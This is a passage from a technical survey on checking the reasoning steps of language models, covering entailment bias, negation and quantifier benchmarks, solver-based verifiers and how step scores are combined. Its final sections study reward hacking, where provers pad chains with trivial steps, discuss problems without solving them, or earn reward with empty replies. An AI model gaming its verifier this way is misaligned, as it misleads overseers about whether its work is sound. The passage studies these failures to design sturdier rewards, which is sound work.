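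In a similar case, the system accepted the conclusion that Djokovic is well paid from the premises that he is a Grand Slam champion and that celebrities are well paid. The entailment model had supplied the missing link that he is a celebrity. With Llama 3 as the entailment model, faulty links of this kind were the main cause of 50 of the system's 61 false acceptances on one set of FOLIO steps. Llama 3 made 125 false acceptances on the same set when it judged whole steps by itself. Splitting the steps therefore cut false acceptances by about half, but it also cut the share of valid steps accepted from 89 to 64 percent.

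In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how often LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B judge entailment by whether they believe the conclusion instead of whether the premise supports it. They used 1,784 pairs from the Levy/Holt dataset, in which premise and conclusion state relations between the same two entities, such as a country and its exports. They first asked each model whether the conclusion, on its own, was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the premise's relation with a random one and asked whether the new premise entailed the conclusion. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the conclusion remained that he is a politician from Texas.

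After such a replacement, the conclusion should almost never follow. GPT-3.5 nevertheless accepted 41.3 percent of the conclusions it believed true and 18.8 percent of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. McKenna and colleagues checked the altered pairs by hand and found that 9.6 percent were true entailments by accident and 3.8 percent were unclear. These pairs inflate the rates somewhat, but they could explain the gap only if nearly all of them had conclusions the model believed.

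With the original premises, GPT-3.5 accepted 77.6 percent of the believed conclusions and 63.6 percent of the others. Replacing the premise lowered acceptance by 36 points for believed conclusions and 45 points for the rest. Both drops are smaller than they would ideally be, since half of the original pairs are not entailments either. They still show that the model used the premise, but less so for conclusions it already believed.

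Telling the model to ignore the truth of the statements hardly helped. The two false acceptance rates fell to 39.0 and 17.6 percent, so the ratio stayed at 2.2. A more effective test of the same bias changes the entities but keeps the logic. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference still holds if the names are changed to Helsinki and Granny Smith apples. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3 percent of the entailments with the original names, 75.7 percent with placeholders such as "location X", and 55.3 percent with common but randomly chosen names. Part of its apparent skill came from recognising familiar facts. A verifier with this weakness would reject valid steps about unfamiliar subjects as well as accept invalid steps about familiar ones.

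The harm is greatest where truth and validity diverge. "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", though both are true. On a scale where random guessing gets 0 and perfect judgement 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on Levy/Holt pairs where the model's belief matched the right label and 10.8 where it didn't. PaLM fell from 79.1 to 31.5 on the same test, but only from 87.1 to 83.4 on the older RTE competition data, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the material. Placeholders narrowed the Levy/Holt gaps for all three models, but also made them rely more on the frequency shortcut, which uses how common each verb is.

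A follow-up, *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024), tries to use the model's knowledge. It has the model generate factual variants of a question and treats the answers as extra evidence about the original. For example, Google owns Gmail but never bought it, so a model that has learned this has evidence against the step from owning to buying. The method suits general relations like these better than steps whose premises describe one particular person, because factual variants may not exist for that person.

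These models are several generations old, but studies from 2026 find the same interference. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removes evidence over several rounds, which also accounts for premises that duplicate each other. As the evidence disappears, the verdict should change from "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information", but Llama-3.1-8B often kept its original verdict on FEVER, a collection of factual claims. The study attributes this to knowledge from training and reports that partly different sets of neurons are active when the model checks a claim from evidence and when it answers from memory. That comparison is weak support, since prompts with such different contents would probably activate different neurons anyway.

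*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) has a better control. It tested language models on grading answers against a reference answer, then swapped the reference for a different one. The judges often failed to follow the new reference when it conflicted with their beliefs. When it agreed with their beliefs, they were nearly as accurate as with the original. So the judges could follow the procedure, but their beliefs interfered. Grading an answer is simpler than judging a deduction, but a step verifier faces the same conflict whenever a premise is false in the real world.

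A larger model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites work by Joren and colleagues in which large models tended to answer when the retrieved text was insufficient, while small ones abstained or made mistakes even when it was sufficient. Llama 3 and DeBERTa differ in a similar way on ProofWriter. The paper also reports that in the second AVeriTeC competition, no fact-checking system scored above 0.1 on claims whose evidence was missing or conflicting. Systems can reach such verdicts for reasons unrelated to reading, so the paper separates cases in which the model itself abstains from those in which a fixed rule overrides it.

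### Mathematical solutions without their question

In mathematics, the question supplies most of the premises. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how a verifier's scores change when the question is removed or altered. The verifiers were reward models, which estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Process reward models score each step, while outcome reward models score the solution as a whole. The researchers sampled 32 solutions per question and measured the change in reward after each alteration. Removing the question generally changed the reward least. Substituting another question changed it more, and changing the numbers in the question had the largest effect, especially on school-level word problems. Cutting half of the solution's steps also changed the reward more than removing the question did.

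They then used the rewards to choose the best of several candidate solutions. A process reward model chose among 16 candidates per question from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and an outcome reward model chose among 8 from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of problems.

| Input to the reward model | Qwen, best of 16 | Llama, best of 8 |
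|---|---|---|
| No reward model (one solution) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with another question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

For Qwen, the reward model adds only 2.1 points, and 1.7 of them remain without the question. The Llama result is more informative because the gain is larger, at 10.4 points, of which 7.4 remain. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on the question, though 3 of the points for Llama do. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is consistent with itself.

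Two features of the design weaken that conclusion. First, a written solution usually repeats the numbers from its question, so the question may be a redundant premise, and a good verifier could find many errors by checking the arithmetic alone. Second, if every candidate answers a different question from the one shown, even a perfect verifier has to reject them all and choose at random, which would give about 24.8 percent. The Llama reward model scored 24.0 percent, which suggests that it did compare question and solution. The more worrying error is a solution that misreads 12 as 21 and then calculates correctly. A verifier that ignores the question can't detect this error, and these averages don't show how common it is.

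*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models detect gaps in a solution. It includes 756 examples in which GPT-4o altered a correct solution so that a necessary condition or assumption was missing. On a score out of 100 that corrects for a general tendency to accept or reject, fourteen process reward models averaged 54.4 on these examples, and people scored 81.6. The same models averaged 61.5 on steps that contradict established facts, so gaps are harder for them to detect than false statements. The best specialised model scored 60.9 on the gaps, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model tested on a smaller sample, scored 63.3. Both models date from early 2025 or before, and stronger ones may now score closer to people. Volunteers judged over 92 percent of the alterations they checked to be correct, so faulty test items can explain only a small part of the difference between models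 and people.

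## Negation, quantifiers and the direction of inference

A verifier that considers every premise can still misjudge a step because of a single word such as "no", "every" or "if". SNLI's crowd workers often wrote true descriptions by replacing a specific word with a more general one, but words like these can make that replacement invalid.

### Upward and downward positions

A position in a sentence is upward monotone if a more general phrase can always replace the phrase there without making a true sentence false. It is downward monotone if a more specific phrase can. Three sentences about dogs show the possible combinations:

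| Sentence | Valid replacement for "dog" | Invalid | Valid replacement for "bark" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some dogs bark | Some animals bark | Some poodles bark | Some dogs make a noise | Some dogs bark at night |
| No dogs bark | No poodles bark | No animals bark | No dogs bark at night | No dogs make a noise |
| Every dog barks | Every poodle barks | Every animal barks | Every dog makes a noise | Every dog barks at night |

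The pattern follows from what the sentences mean as statements about sets. If D is the set of dogs and B the set of things that bark, then

- "some dogs bark" means D ∩ B ≠ ∅,
- "no dogs bark" means D ∩ B = ∅,
- "every dog barks" means D ⊆ B.

"Some" is upward in both positions because two sets that overlap still overlap after either one grows. "No" is downward in both positions because two sets that don't overlap still don't after either one shrinks. "Every D is B" is downward in D and upward in B because D stays inside B when D shrinks or B grows.

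In some positions, a word can be replaced by neither a broader nor a narrower one. "Exactly three dogs bark" does not entail that exactly three poodles bark or that exactly three animals bark. Many words besides "no" and "every" create downward positions. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, list "deny", "lack of", "rarely", "without" and "if" among them. When one such word is in the scope of another, the direction reverses twice. "Not every dog barks" therefore entails "Not every animal barks", although "dog" in "Every dog barks" can be replaced only by a narrower word.

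The condition of a rule is a downward position, so these positions matter for proofs. "If a sample contains metal, the laboratory rejects it" entails the same rule for samples that contain lead, and a prover narrows a rule like this whenever it applies the rule to a particular case. Inferences from photo captions rarely require such narrowing, because captions mostly affirm things, and a shorter or more general conclusion usually follows from an affirmative sentence. A classifier that learned this regularity would wrongly accept "No dogs bark" from "No dogs bark at night", an inference that also fits the overlap heuristics that McCoy and colleagues tested.

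### Steps that one word makes invalid

The invented steps below are all valid. Changing one word in the premises makes each of them invalid.

| Form | Valid step | Change that makes it invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Modus tollens (denying a rule's result to deny its condition) | If the seal is broken, the light is red. The light is not red. → The seal is not broken. | "If" becomes "Unless" |
| Syllogism with "some" | All imported drugs are taxed. Some vaccines are imported drugs. → Some vaccines are taxed. | "All" becomes "Some" |
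| "Only if" | The trial continues only if the board agrees. The trial continues. → The board agrees. | "only" disappears |
| Scope of "not" | The drug did not help any patient. Anna is a patient. → The drug did not help Anna. | "any" becomes "every" |

"The light is red unless the seal is broken" means that the light is red whenever the seal is intact, so if the light is not red, the seal is broken. If only some imported drugs are taxed, imported vaccines may be untaxed. "The trial will continue if the board agrees" means that the board's agreement is enough to keep the trial going, but without "only" before "if", the trial might also continue for another reason. A drug that did not help every patient may still have helped Anna.

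Each invalid twin has the same conclusion as the valid step and nearly the same words in its premises, so clues in the conclusion and counts of shared words can't separate the two. A test should also score pairs, because a verifier that accepts every step judges half of the eight steps correctly but gets none of the four pairs right.

### What the negation tests found

Classifiers see few examples in which negation matters. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, found that the share of sentences containing a negation ranged from 9 percent in Wikipedia to 30 percent in written conversations. The share was 23 percent in MultiNLI, but 7 percent in the RTE competition data and 1.2 percent in SNLI.

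They also examined 100 pairs with a negation from each dataset and found that dropping the negation would leave the label unchanged in 76 percent of the RTE pairs, 48 percent of the SNLI pairs and 52 percent of the MultiNLI pairs. For example, an SNLI premise about a man with no shirt performing with a baton entails that he is doing things with a baton, whether or not he is wearing a shirt. In MultiNLI, 78 percent of the negations in entailed pairs could be dropped without changing the label, against 24 percent in contradictions. Training on such data does little to make a classifier check a negation carefully before it predicts "entailment".

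Hossain and colleagues then built pairs in which negation does matter. They took 500 pairs from each dataset and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, of the conclusion, or of both, which gave 4,500 new pairs. People had to label the new pairs because the original labels don't determine the new ones. In one MultiNLI pair, the premise that the lot under a building had been vacant entails that the lot had been vacant. In one SNLI pair, the premise that two people are working on computers entails that they are near the computers.

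| Premise | Conclusion | Vacant lot | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | As written | Entailment | Entailment |
| Negated | As written | Contradiction | Neutral |
| As written | Negated | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Negated | Negated | Entailment | Neutral |

The two sentences about the lot mean nearly the same thing, so negating both preserves the entailment. Working on computers implies being near them, but negation reverses the direction of inference, so people who are not working on computers may still be sitting next to them. The strong classifiers of 2020, trained on the original datasets, did badly on the new negated pairs. Further training on some of these pairs did not fix this for the pairs from MultiNLI, which have longer texts.

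Classifiers can also react too strongly to negation. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Wallace and colleagues in which adding negation words to SNLI conclusions reduced accuracy on entailed and neutral pairs almost to zero. The weakness extends beyond inference data. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) found that, across eight datasets for six language tasks, models did substantially worse on examples with a negation, especially when the negation was important.

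### The Monotonicity Entailment Dataset

Yanaka and colleagues tested the direction of inference with the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED). A program parsed ordinary sentences and marked a position in each as upward or downward. Crowd workers replaced the phrase there with a more specific one, and the pair was labeled entailment if the position was downward and non-entailment if it was upward. Three other workers judged each of the 15,339 pairs, and the researchers kept only the 3,354 on which all three agreed with the computed label. The low share is partly due to unnatural sentences, but it also suggests that people find such inferences hard. The researchers then swapped premise and conclusion where possible and added examples from linguistics publications and older test sets, which brought the total to 5,382.

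BERT trained on MultiNLI judged 82.7 percent of the upward pairs correctly but only 22.8 percent of the downward ones, where guessing would give 50. So it mostly treated downward positions as if they were upward. A verifier that does this rejects valid narrowing and accepts invalid widening. BERT got about 2,524 of the 3,270 downward pairs wrong, and only 2,072 of the 3,270 are entailed. Even if it rejected every entailed pair, it must also have accepted about 452 of the 1,198 non-entailed downward pairs, so it accepted at least 38 percent of them.

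BERT and the other models tested all failed on the same 394 problems, and 148 of those problems involve "few". "Few of the students read novels" entails "Few of the students read Russian novels", but "A few of the students read novels" does not entail "A few of the students read Russian novels". When Yanaka and colleagues replaced "few" with "a few", or deleted it, BERT gave the same answers.

### Whether training on such examples generalises

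MultiNLI's training set contains only 77 downward inferences, so the researchers added about 36,000 automatically generated monotonicity examples, most of them downward. Accuracy on downward pairs rose to 70.3 percent, but the results for particular constructions show that BERT had not learned the general rule:

| MED problems | Number | BERT trained on MultiNLI | With the added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
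| Upward, all | 1,820 | 82.7% | 76.0% |
| Downward, all | 3,270 | 22.8% | 70.3% |
| Downward, with "if" or similar words | 120 | 15.8% | 20.0% |
| Downward, with "or" | 138 | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Two reversals, so upward | 240 | 74.2% | 28.7% |

"Every cook who is not a tall man ran" has two reversals and entails "Every cook who is not a man ran". Before the added training, BERT probably got such pairs right by treating every position as upward. Afterwards, it apparently took "every" or "not" as a sign of a downward position, without counting how many there were. The pairs with "or" have a similar explanation. "Not many campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold" entails "Not many campers have caught a cold", and a model that accepts any shortened sentence gets this right by accident. The low score on conditionals is the most worrying for proofs, since so many proofs depend on rules.

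When the researchers trained BERT on generated examples of inference in only one direction, it improved in that direction and got worse in the other. They conclude that accuracy depended on which direction was more common in training. *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning* (2021) instead builds a sentence's grammatical structure into the network and reports good results for both directions.

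Geiger and colleagues' MoNLI (2020) consists of SNLI sentences altered so that the label depends on replacing one word with a more general or more specific one. One of its two parts uses negated sentences. According to *ScoNe* (2023), BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI failed on MoNLI and MED but succeeded after further training on examples from them. Success on MoNLI doesn't show that a model can handle quantifiers, because, as *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) points out, its downward examples all use "not", whereas MED also has quantifiers.

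Combinations of negation and quantifiers remain hard for entailment classifiers. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) tests negations that cover only part of a sentence, as in "Not the first time that they pulled that off", which implies that they did pull it off. The best model, a RoBERTa classifier with extra training on the pairs of Hossain and colleagues, still had the most trouble where a negation was combined with a quantifier. The models also answered "entailment" more often when the conclusion had no negation, which makes false acceptances more likely.

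Larger language models did not solve the problem at first. In *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), scores on most negation tests for inference were low, and the largest model often did worse than smaller ones, even when the prompt said that the task required reasoning about negation. Newer models do better, but unevenly. *LogicTrack* (2026) reports how often seven models correctly judged whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. On a task from a 2026 competition about separating formal reasoning from content, Gemini-2.5 was right in 93.7 percent of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 60.5 percent and GPT-5-nano in 50.8 percent. GPT-5-nano answered every ProofWriter question correctly but only 71.7 percent on FOLIO, whose sentences are more varied. The strongest models of late 2026 may well score higher.

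### Leaving the logical words to a solver

VANESSA, the system that Sadeddine and Suchanek built, avoids asking a classifier about words such as "if" and "every". The classifier compares only short sentences taken from the step, and a solver, a program that applies fixed rules of deduction, handles the logical symbols that join them. One of their examples is the valid step from the Zelda chain, which has two premises:

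- The game "Legend of Zelda" was acclaimed by the critics. (A)
- If a game is acclaimed by the critics, it sold 1m units.

The conclusion is that 1m copies of Legend of Zelda were sold (E). VANESSA parses the rule's grammar and fills in the only named thing in the step, which gives (B ∧ C) ⇒ D, where

- B is "Legend of Zelda is a game",
- C is "Legend of Zelda is acclaimed by the critics",
- D is "Legend of Zelda sold 1m units".

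The classifier then classifies A as entailing B, A as entailing C, and D as entailing E. The solver derives B and C from A, D from B, C and the rule, and E from D. The step passes, and a person can inspect each link.

VANESSA checks whether a fact entails a rule's condition or the step's conclusion, but not whether it entails a rule's result. Otherwise, the classifier might find that some unrelated fact entails the rule's result, D, and the solver could then reach D without establishing the rule's condition. The argument about Djokovic passed because VANESSA allows the link from fact to conclusion.

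Sadeddine and Suchanek also had to change the solver. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so one pair of conflicting statements would let every conclusion pass. Their solver blocks such proofs. On the ProofWriter steps with negated sentences, VANESSA with Llama 3 as its classifier has a precision of 0.99, compared with 0.70 when it uses a conventional solver. By the formula used earlier, the false acceptance rates are about 1 and 48 percent, respectively.

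The next table compares systems on three sets of steps from their benchmark. Each cell gives the share of valid steps accepted, then the derived share of invalid steps accepted. LINC, an earlier system, uses a language model to translate whole sentences into logic for a solver.

| Verifier | ProofWriter, negation | FOLIO, written by Llama 3 | EntailmentBank, irrelevant replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
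| DeBERTa alone | 26% / 4% | 62% / 38% | 87% / 33% |
| Llama 3 alone | 88% / 5% | 89% / 63% | 98% / 71% |
| VANESSA, exact string matching | 100% / 0% | 26% / 2% | 4% / 2% |
| VANESSA with DeBERTa | 75% / 1% | 56% / 19% | 46% / 35% |
| VANESSA with Llama 3 | 93% / 1% | 64% / 30% | 75% / 44% |
| LINC | 83% / 1% | 55% / 17% | 27% / 5% |

The FOLIO column is the best evidence for this approach. Adding the solver to DeBERTa halves the false acceptances and lowers recall by only six points. On EntailmentBank, the solver makes DeBERTa worse. Many steps there combine facts without an "if" or "every" that the solver could use, such as inferring that hunting can cause extinction from the facts that hunting reduces animal populations and that a reduced population can lead to extinction. Exact string matching, which needs no classifier, accepts almost no invalid steps on any of the three sets, but it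 rejects most valid steps whose wording varies.

### Errors in the links and in the translation

The remaining false acceptances on FOLIO came from wrong links between short sentences and from faulty parsing. With Llama 3, faulty parsing caused 11 and wrong links caused the rest. With DeBERTa, wrong links caused 27 and faulty parsing caused 9. Even after a faulty parse, an invalid step usually passes only if there is also a wrong link. LINC has no such links, and all 31 of its false acceptances came from the translation. The solver thus removes errors about logical form, but the classifier can still introduce world knowledge through the links between short sentences.

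The translation can also lose the difference between "any" and "every". VANESSA's published patterns treat both words as marking general statements about all members of a group, except when "not" stands directly before the word, as in "not every patient". In "The drug did not help every patient", "help" separates the two words, so the patterns would apparently turn the sentence into "for every patient, the drug did not help them". That is the correct reading of "The drug did not help any patient", and the solver would then accept the invalid step about Anna. The patterns also leave "some" inside the short sentences, so syllogisms with "some" still depend on the classifier.

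*VeriCoT* uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the translation, and adds a way to handle unstated premises. In its main example, a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent, and Charlie, born in 2005, lives with his parent Bob. The step to check is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The solver can't derive this because no premise relates age to birth year. The language model then proposes the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. With this premise the solver derives the step, because 2023 − 2005 = 18.

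The next step, that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies, follows from the rule for children under 21. The solver gets this downward inference right by arithmetic. The reverse inference, from a rule for children up to 18 to one for all children under 21, would be invalid.

The same example shows how easily people misjudge the direction of inference. The developers write that the solver would report a contradiction if the step claimed that Charlie is at most 15. But the premises establish only that Charlie is at most 18, so Charlie could still be 15 or younger. By the developers' definitions, the claim is neither proved nor contradicted, so VeriCoT would look for a further premise to support it.

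The added premises do most of the work. The table gives the share of reasoning chains that pass, with and without them, and the share of passing chains that reach the right answer:

| Dataset | Pass without added premises | Pass with added premises | Right answers among passing chains | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
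| SARA (tax law) | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

On ProofWriter, passing is a strong sign of a right answer, while on BioASQ it adds only three points. Neither result measures whether the steps are valid. A second language model checked the added premises and rated 84 to 93 percent of the commonsense ones acceptable. The system's developers acknowledge that both the translation and the premises can be wrong, so the solver's proof covers only the formulas.

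When VeriCoT rejected a chain, the developers gave the model the errors and had it revise the chain. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45.2 to 60.1 percent, while answer accuracy fell from 75.8 to 74.1 percent. On BioASQ and SARA, the pass rate rose by 8 to 10 points and accuracy by about one point.

### Checking which facts a step used, and checking during generation

A solver can also prove a step from facts that the prover never used, as with Llama 3's reversed rule about Sam the tumpus. *NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing facts in the context and using the changes in the model's output to estimate which facts influenced each step. A solver and a language model acting as entailment judge then check the step twice, once against the whole context and once against only the influential facts. The method reportedly outperformed three other tests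 of whether explanations are faithful, on three question-answering datasets. The second check comes closer to testing whether the prover's own reasoning holds, but it can be wrong if the estimate of influence is wrong.

LogicTrack checks each step as soon as the prover writes it, so that a bad step can't spread into later ones. A language model translates the step, and a solver tests it. The score is

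score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification.

Fidelity is 1 if the premises don't contradict each other and come from the text or acceptable common knowledge, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if the premises refute it or the translation fails. If the solver can't decide either way, the step gets partial credit α, between 0 and 1. If the score or the running average is too low, the prover rewrites the step.

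The partial credit may be a weak point. The developers justify it by saying that the solver may just be unable to decide such a step. But the premises of a plausible invalid step usually neither prove nor refute its conclusion, and the definition seems to give that step partial credit too. With λ and α both at 0.5, such a step from acceptable premises would score 0.75 and pass any threshold below that.

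The results on FOLIO show what the rewriting changes:

| Model | Right answers, before | Right answers, with LogicTrack | Unverified steps, before | Unverified steps, with LogicTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 79.3% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | 74.1% | 34.7% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.7% | 73.3% | 38.8% | 31.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3% | 45.7% | 41.9% | 17.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 54.3% | 33.8% | 26.7% |
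| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.5% | 65.5% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.0% | 75.0% | 42.1% | 28.0% |

The share of unverified steps fell for every model, most of all for Gemini-2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, the only two whose accuracy also fell. The same solver guided the rewriting and counted the unverified steps, so part of the decline may come from steps that are easier to translate rather than from better reasoning. Gemini-2.5 answered 99 percent of ProntoQA's questions correctly while 64 percent of its steps went unverified, which suggests that many unverified steps were sound and only the translation or the solver failed.

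An experiment on SARA tested the two parts of the score, the premise check and the inference check, separately. With GPT-4o-mini, the premise check alone raised accuracy by 10.7 points, and the inference check alone raised it by 12.9, the same gain as the full score. With Llama-3.1-8B, the premise check alone raised accuracy by 11.0 points and the full score by 10.7, but the premise check left 49 percent of the steps unverified, compared with 10 percent for the full score.

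## Steps that are valid but advance nothing

A solver that handled every "not", "every" and "if" correctly would still accept the step from "The cat is blue" to "The cat is blue". Every sentence entails itself, since no situation makes it both true and false. Extra premises change nothing, so for any set of premises P and any sentence c in that set,

P ⊢ c.

Any premise entails itself, so an ideal entailment classifier gives a copied premise the highest possible score. Better training cannot remove this behaviour without making the classifier wrong about entailment. The classifier checks only whether a conclusion follows, but a proof also has to move closer to its goal. Ranking candidates by score makes the problem worse, because a system that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate will choose a copied premise scored 0.99 over a useful inference scored 0.93.

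A step that adds nothing is hard to define exactly. In strict logic no deduction adds information, because its conclusion already holds in every situation that the premises allow. A practical test is to flag a step as trivial if one premise alone entails the conclusion. This test doesn't flag "Harry is red", which needs both the rule about kind people and the fact that Harry is kind. But it would flag the step from "The sample contains lead" to "The sample contains metal", which a later rule about metal may need. Whether a step is trivial therefore depends partly on what the rest of the proof needs.

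### Four forms of empty progress

Suppose a prover has to show that a ferry will not sail on Friday. It knows that the wind will be above 60 km/h that day and that the ferry does not sail in winds above 60 km/h. One step would finish the proof. These invented steps give the appearance of work instead:

| Form | Premises | Conclusion | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated premise | The wind will be above 60 km/h on Friday. | On Friday, the wind will exceed 60 km/h. | Yes |
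| Added premise | The wind will be above 60 km/h on Friday. The ferry does not sail in winds above 60 km/h. The ferry has a café. | The ferry will not sail on Friday. | Yes |
| Tiny step | The wind will be above 60 km/h on Friday. | The wind will be above 50 km/h on Friday. | Yes |
| Overloaded step | The wind will be above 50 km/h on Friday. The ferry crosses open water. | The ferry will not sail on Friday. | No |

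A verifier that accepts the first three judges entailment correctly. The café does not affect validity, but it misleads a reader about what the conclusion depends on. The RDTE dataset has separate scores for irrelevant and redundant premises. A prover can write any number of tiny steps, such as going from 50 km/h to 40 and then to 30.

The whole argument depends on the overloaded step. If nine tiny steps come before it, the verifier can reject it and still pass 90 percent of the proof. If the verifier wrongly accepts it, the proof looks fully checked. The overloaded step need not come last. Dalvi and colleagues describe a generated tree in which an earlier step should have concluded that longitudinal waves are also called compression waves. That step stated the final conclusion instead, and the last step merely repeated it.

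### How often provers write them unprompted

Dalvi and colleagues trained their provers only to imitate human-written trees, without feedback from a verifier. They examined 100 steps from generated trees that differed from the human ones. Thirty steps were correct and another 13 were nearly correct. Of the steps they classed as invalid, 41 percent repeated one of the premises, 47 percent did not follow, and 12 percent were correct but irrelevant or different from the human version. A perfect entailment classifier would have accepted the first and last groups, which made up 53 percent of the invalid steps.

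The researchers suspect that the prover learned to copy because many human-written conclusions share most of their words with a premise. For example, one training step combines the premise that an animal needs warmth as winter comes with the premise that thick fur can be used for keeping warm, and concludes that thick fur can be used for keeping warm as the season changes to winter. They suggest changing the training objective to reward conclusions that differ from the premises.

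The prover in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2022) writes one step at a time and searches for new premises before each. In 50 faulty trees, repetition accounted for 17 percent of the step errors, and another 27 percent were correct steps that were irrelevant, misplaced or different from the human tree. The samples are small and the provers differ in size as well as method, so the lower repetition rate here does not show that working step by step reduces copying.

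Whole explanations can also be valid but explain little. When Dalvi and colleagues had a prover generate its own premises for questions from other subjects, about 35 percent of a sample of its trees were valid and had real content. About a quarter of the rest were valid but largely repeated the question and answer, and these made up nearly a third of all the valid trees.

### Combining the scores of a padded chain

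Whether padding pays depends on how a system turns step scores into one score for the chain. Take a chain whose steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and add seven trivial steps that score 0.99 each:

| Rule | Three steps | With seven trivial steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps above 0.5 | 67% | 90% |
| Sum | 2.10 | 9.03 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Padding a chain with trivial valid steps raises the sum and mean of its step scores and the share of steps accepted, although the doubtful step is as doubtful as before. The minimum score doesn't change, and the product falls slightly because even a trivial step rarely scores exactly 1.

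Multiplying the step scores also penalizes longer proofs. Ten careful steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, while three rougher steps at 0.85 give 0.61, so a prover can raise its score by making bigger leaps. Taking the minimum instead rewards a prover for splitting steps. If it divides a leap that scores 0.80 into four steps at 0.95, the minimum rises to 0.95, although the chance that all four hold is 0.81 if the doubts are independent. The higher score is fair if the smaller steps are easier to check, but it doesn't reflect the doubt that adds up across them.

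There is a logical reason to score a chain by the minimum of its step scores rather than the mean. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels a partial chain as wrong once it contains an error, and keeps that label however many correct steps follow. A score that rises with those later steps, as the mean can, therefore measures something other than correctness.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, normally adds up the rewards for later steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) warns that a prover can then get a very high total by repeating unnecessary steps. It proposes two fixes, Clip and Delta. Clip gives most steps a reward of 0 and only low-scoring steps a negative reward, so extra good steps add nothing to the total. Delta rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. These differences largely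 cancel when added, so the total stays bounded. Under Clip, an answer with no steps also gets 0, the maximum, so the prover needs a separate reward for answering correctly.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared training on the sum of step scores with training on the minimum. Their process reward model gave positive scores to opening steps that only discussed the problem and negative scores to faulty attempts at solving it, so training on the sum pushed the prover towards discussing problems without solving them. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five sets of problems was about 30 percent, below the untrained model's 39.5 percent. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps and the average reached 49.3 percent, though the prover later earned reward without solving problems, in some cases by writing an empty reply.

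Cheng and colleagues implement the minimum approximately. They replace each reward rᵢ with

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and add up the results. At their setting of T = 0.1, the lowest reward gets nearly all the weight. For the three scores above, the total is 0.41, and seven trivial steps raise it only to 0.42. A hundred trivial steps raise it to 0.53, however, so the approximation leaks if a prover pads heavily. The leak would be smaller with their reward model, because its negative scores for wrong steps widen the gap between good and bad.

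### Measuring whether a step helps

A minimum over entailment scores makes padding useless but not costly. In Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, a second score, informativeness, makes it costly. A language model estimates how probable the chain's answer is, given the steps so far, before and after each new step:

gain of step i = log P(answer | steps 1 to i) − log P(answer | steps 1 to i − 1).

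If a step raises the probability of the answer from 0.40 to 0.80, the gain is log 2, or 0.69. Repeating the step leaves the probability at 0.80, so the gain is 0. A chain's informativeness is the lowest gain of any of its steps, so a chain with even one padding step like this has an informativeness of at most 0.

Prasad and colleagues tested this by inserting one kind of padding at a time into EntailmentBank chains. The table gives Somers' D, a correlation that is 1 if a measure always ranks clean chains above padded ones and 0 if its ranking is random. ROSCOE is an older set of measures that includes direct checks for repetition.

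| Padding | ReCEval | Best ROSCOE measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a step | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrase of a step | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.67 | 0.54 |

ReCEval does better when the wording changes, which is the harder case, and worse on exact copies, which a simple comparison of sentences can find.

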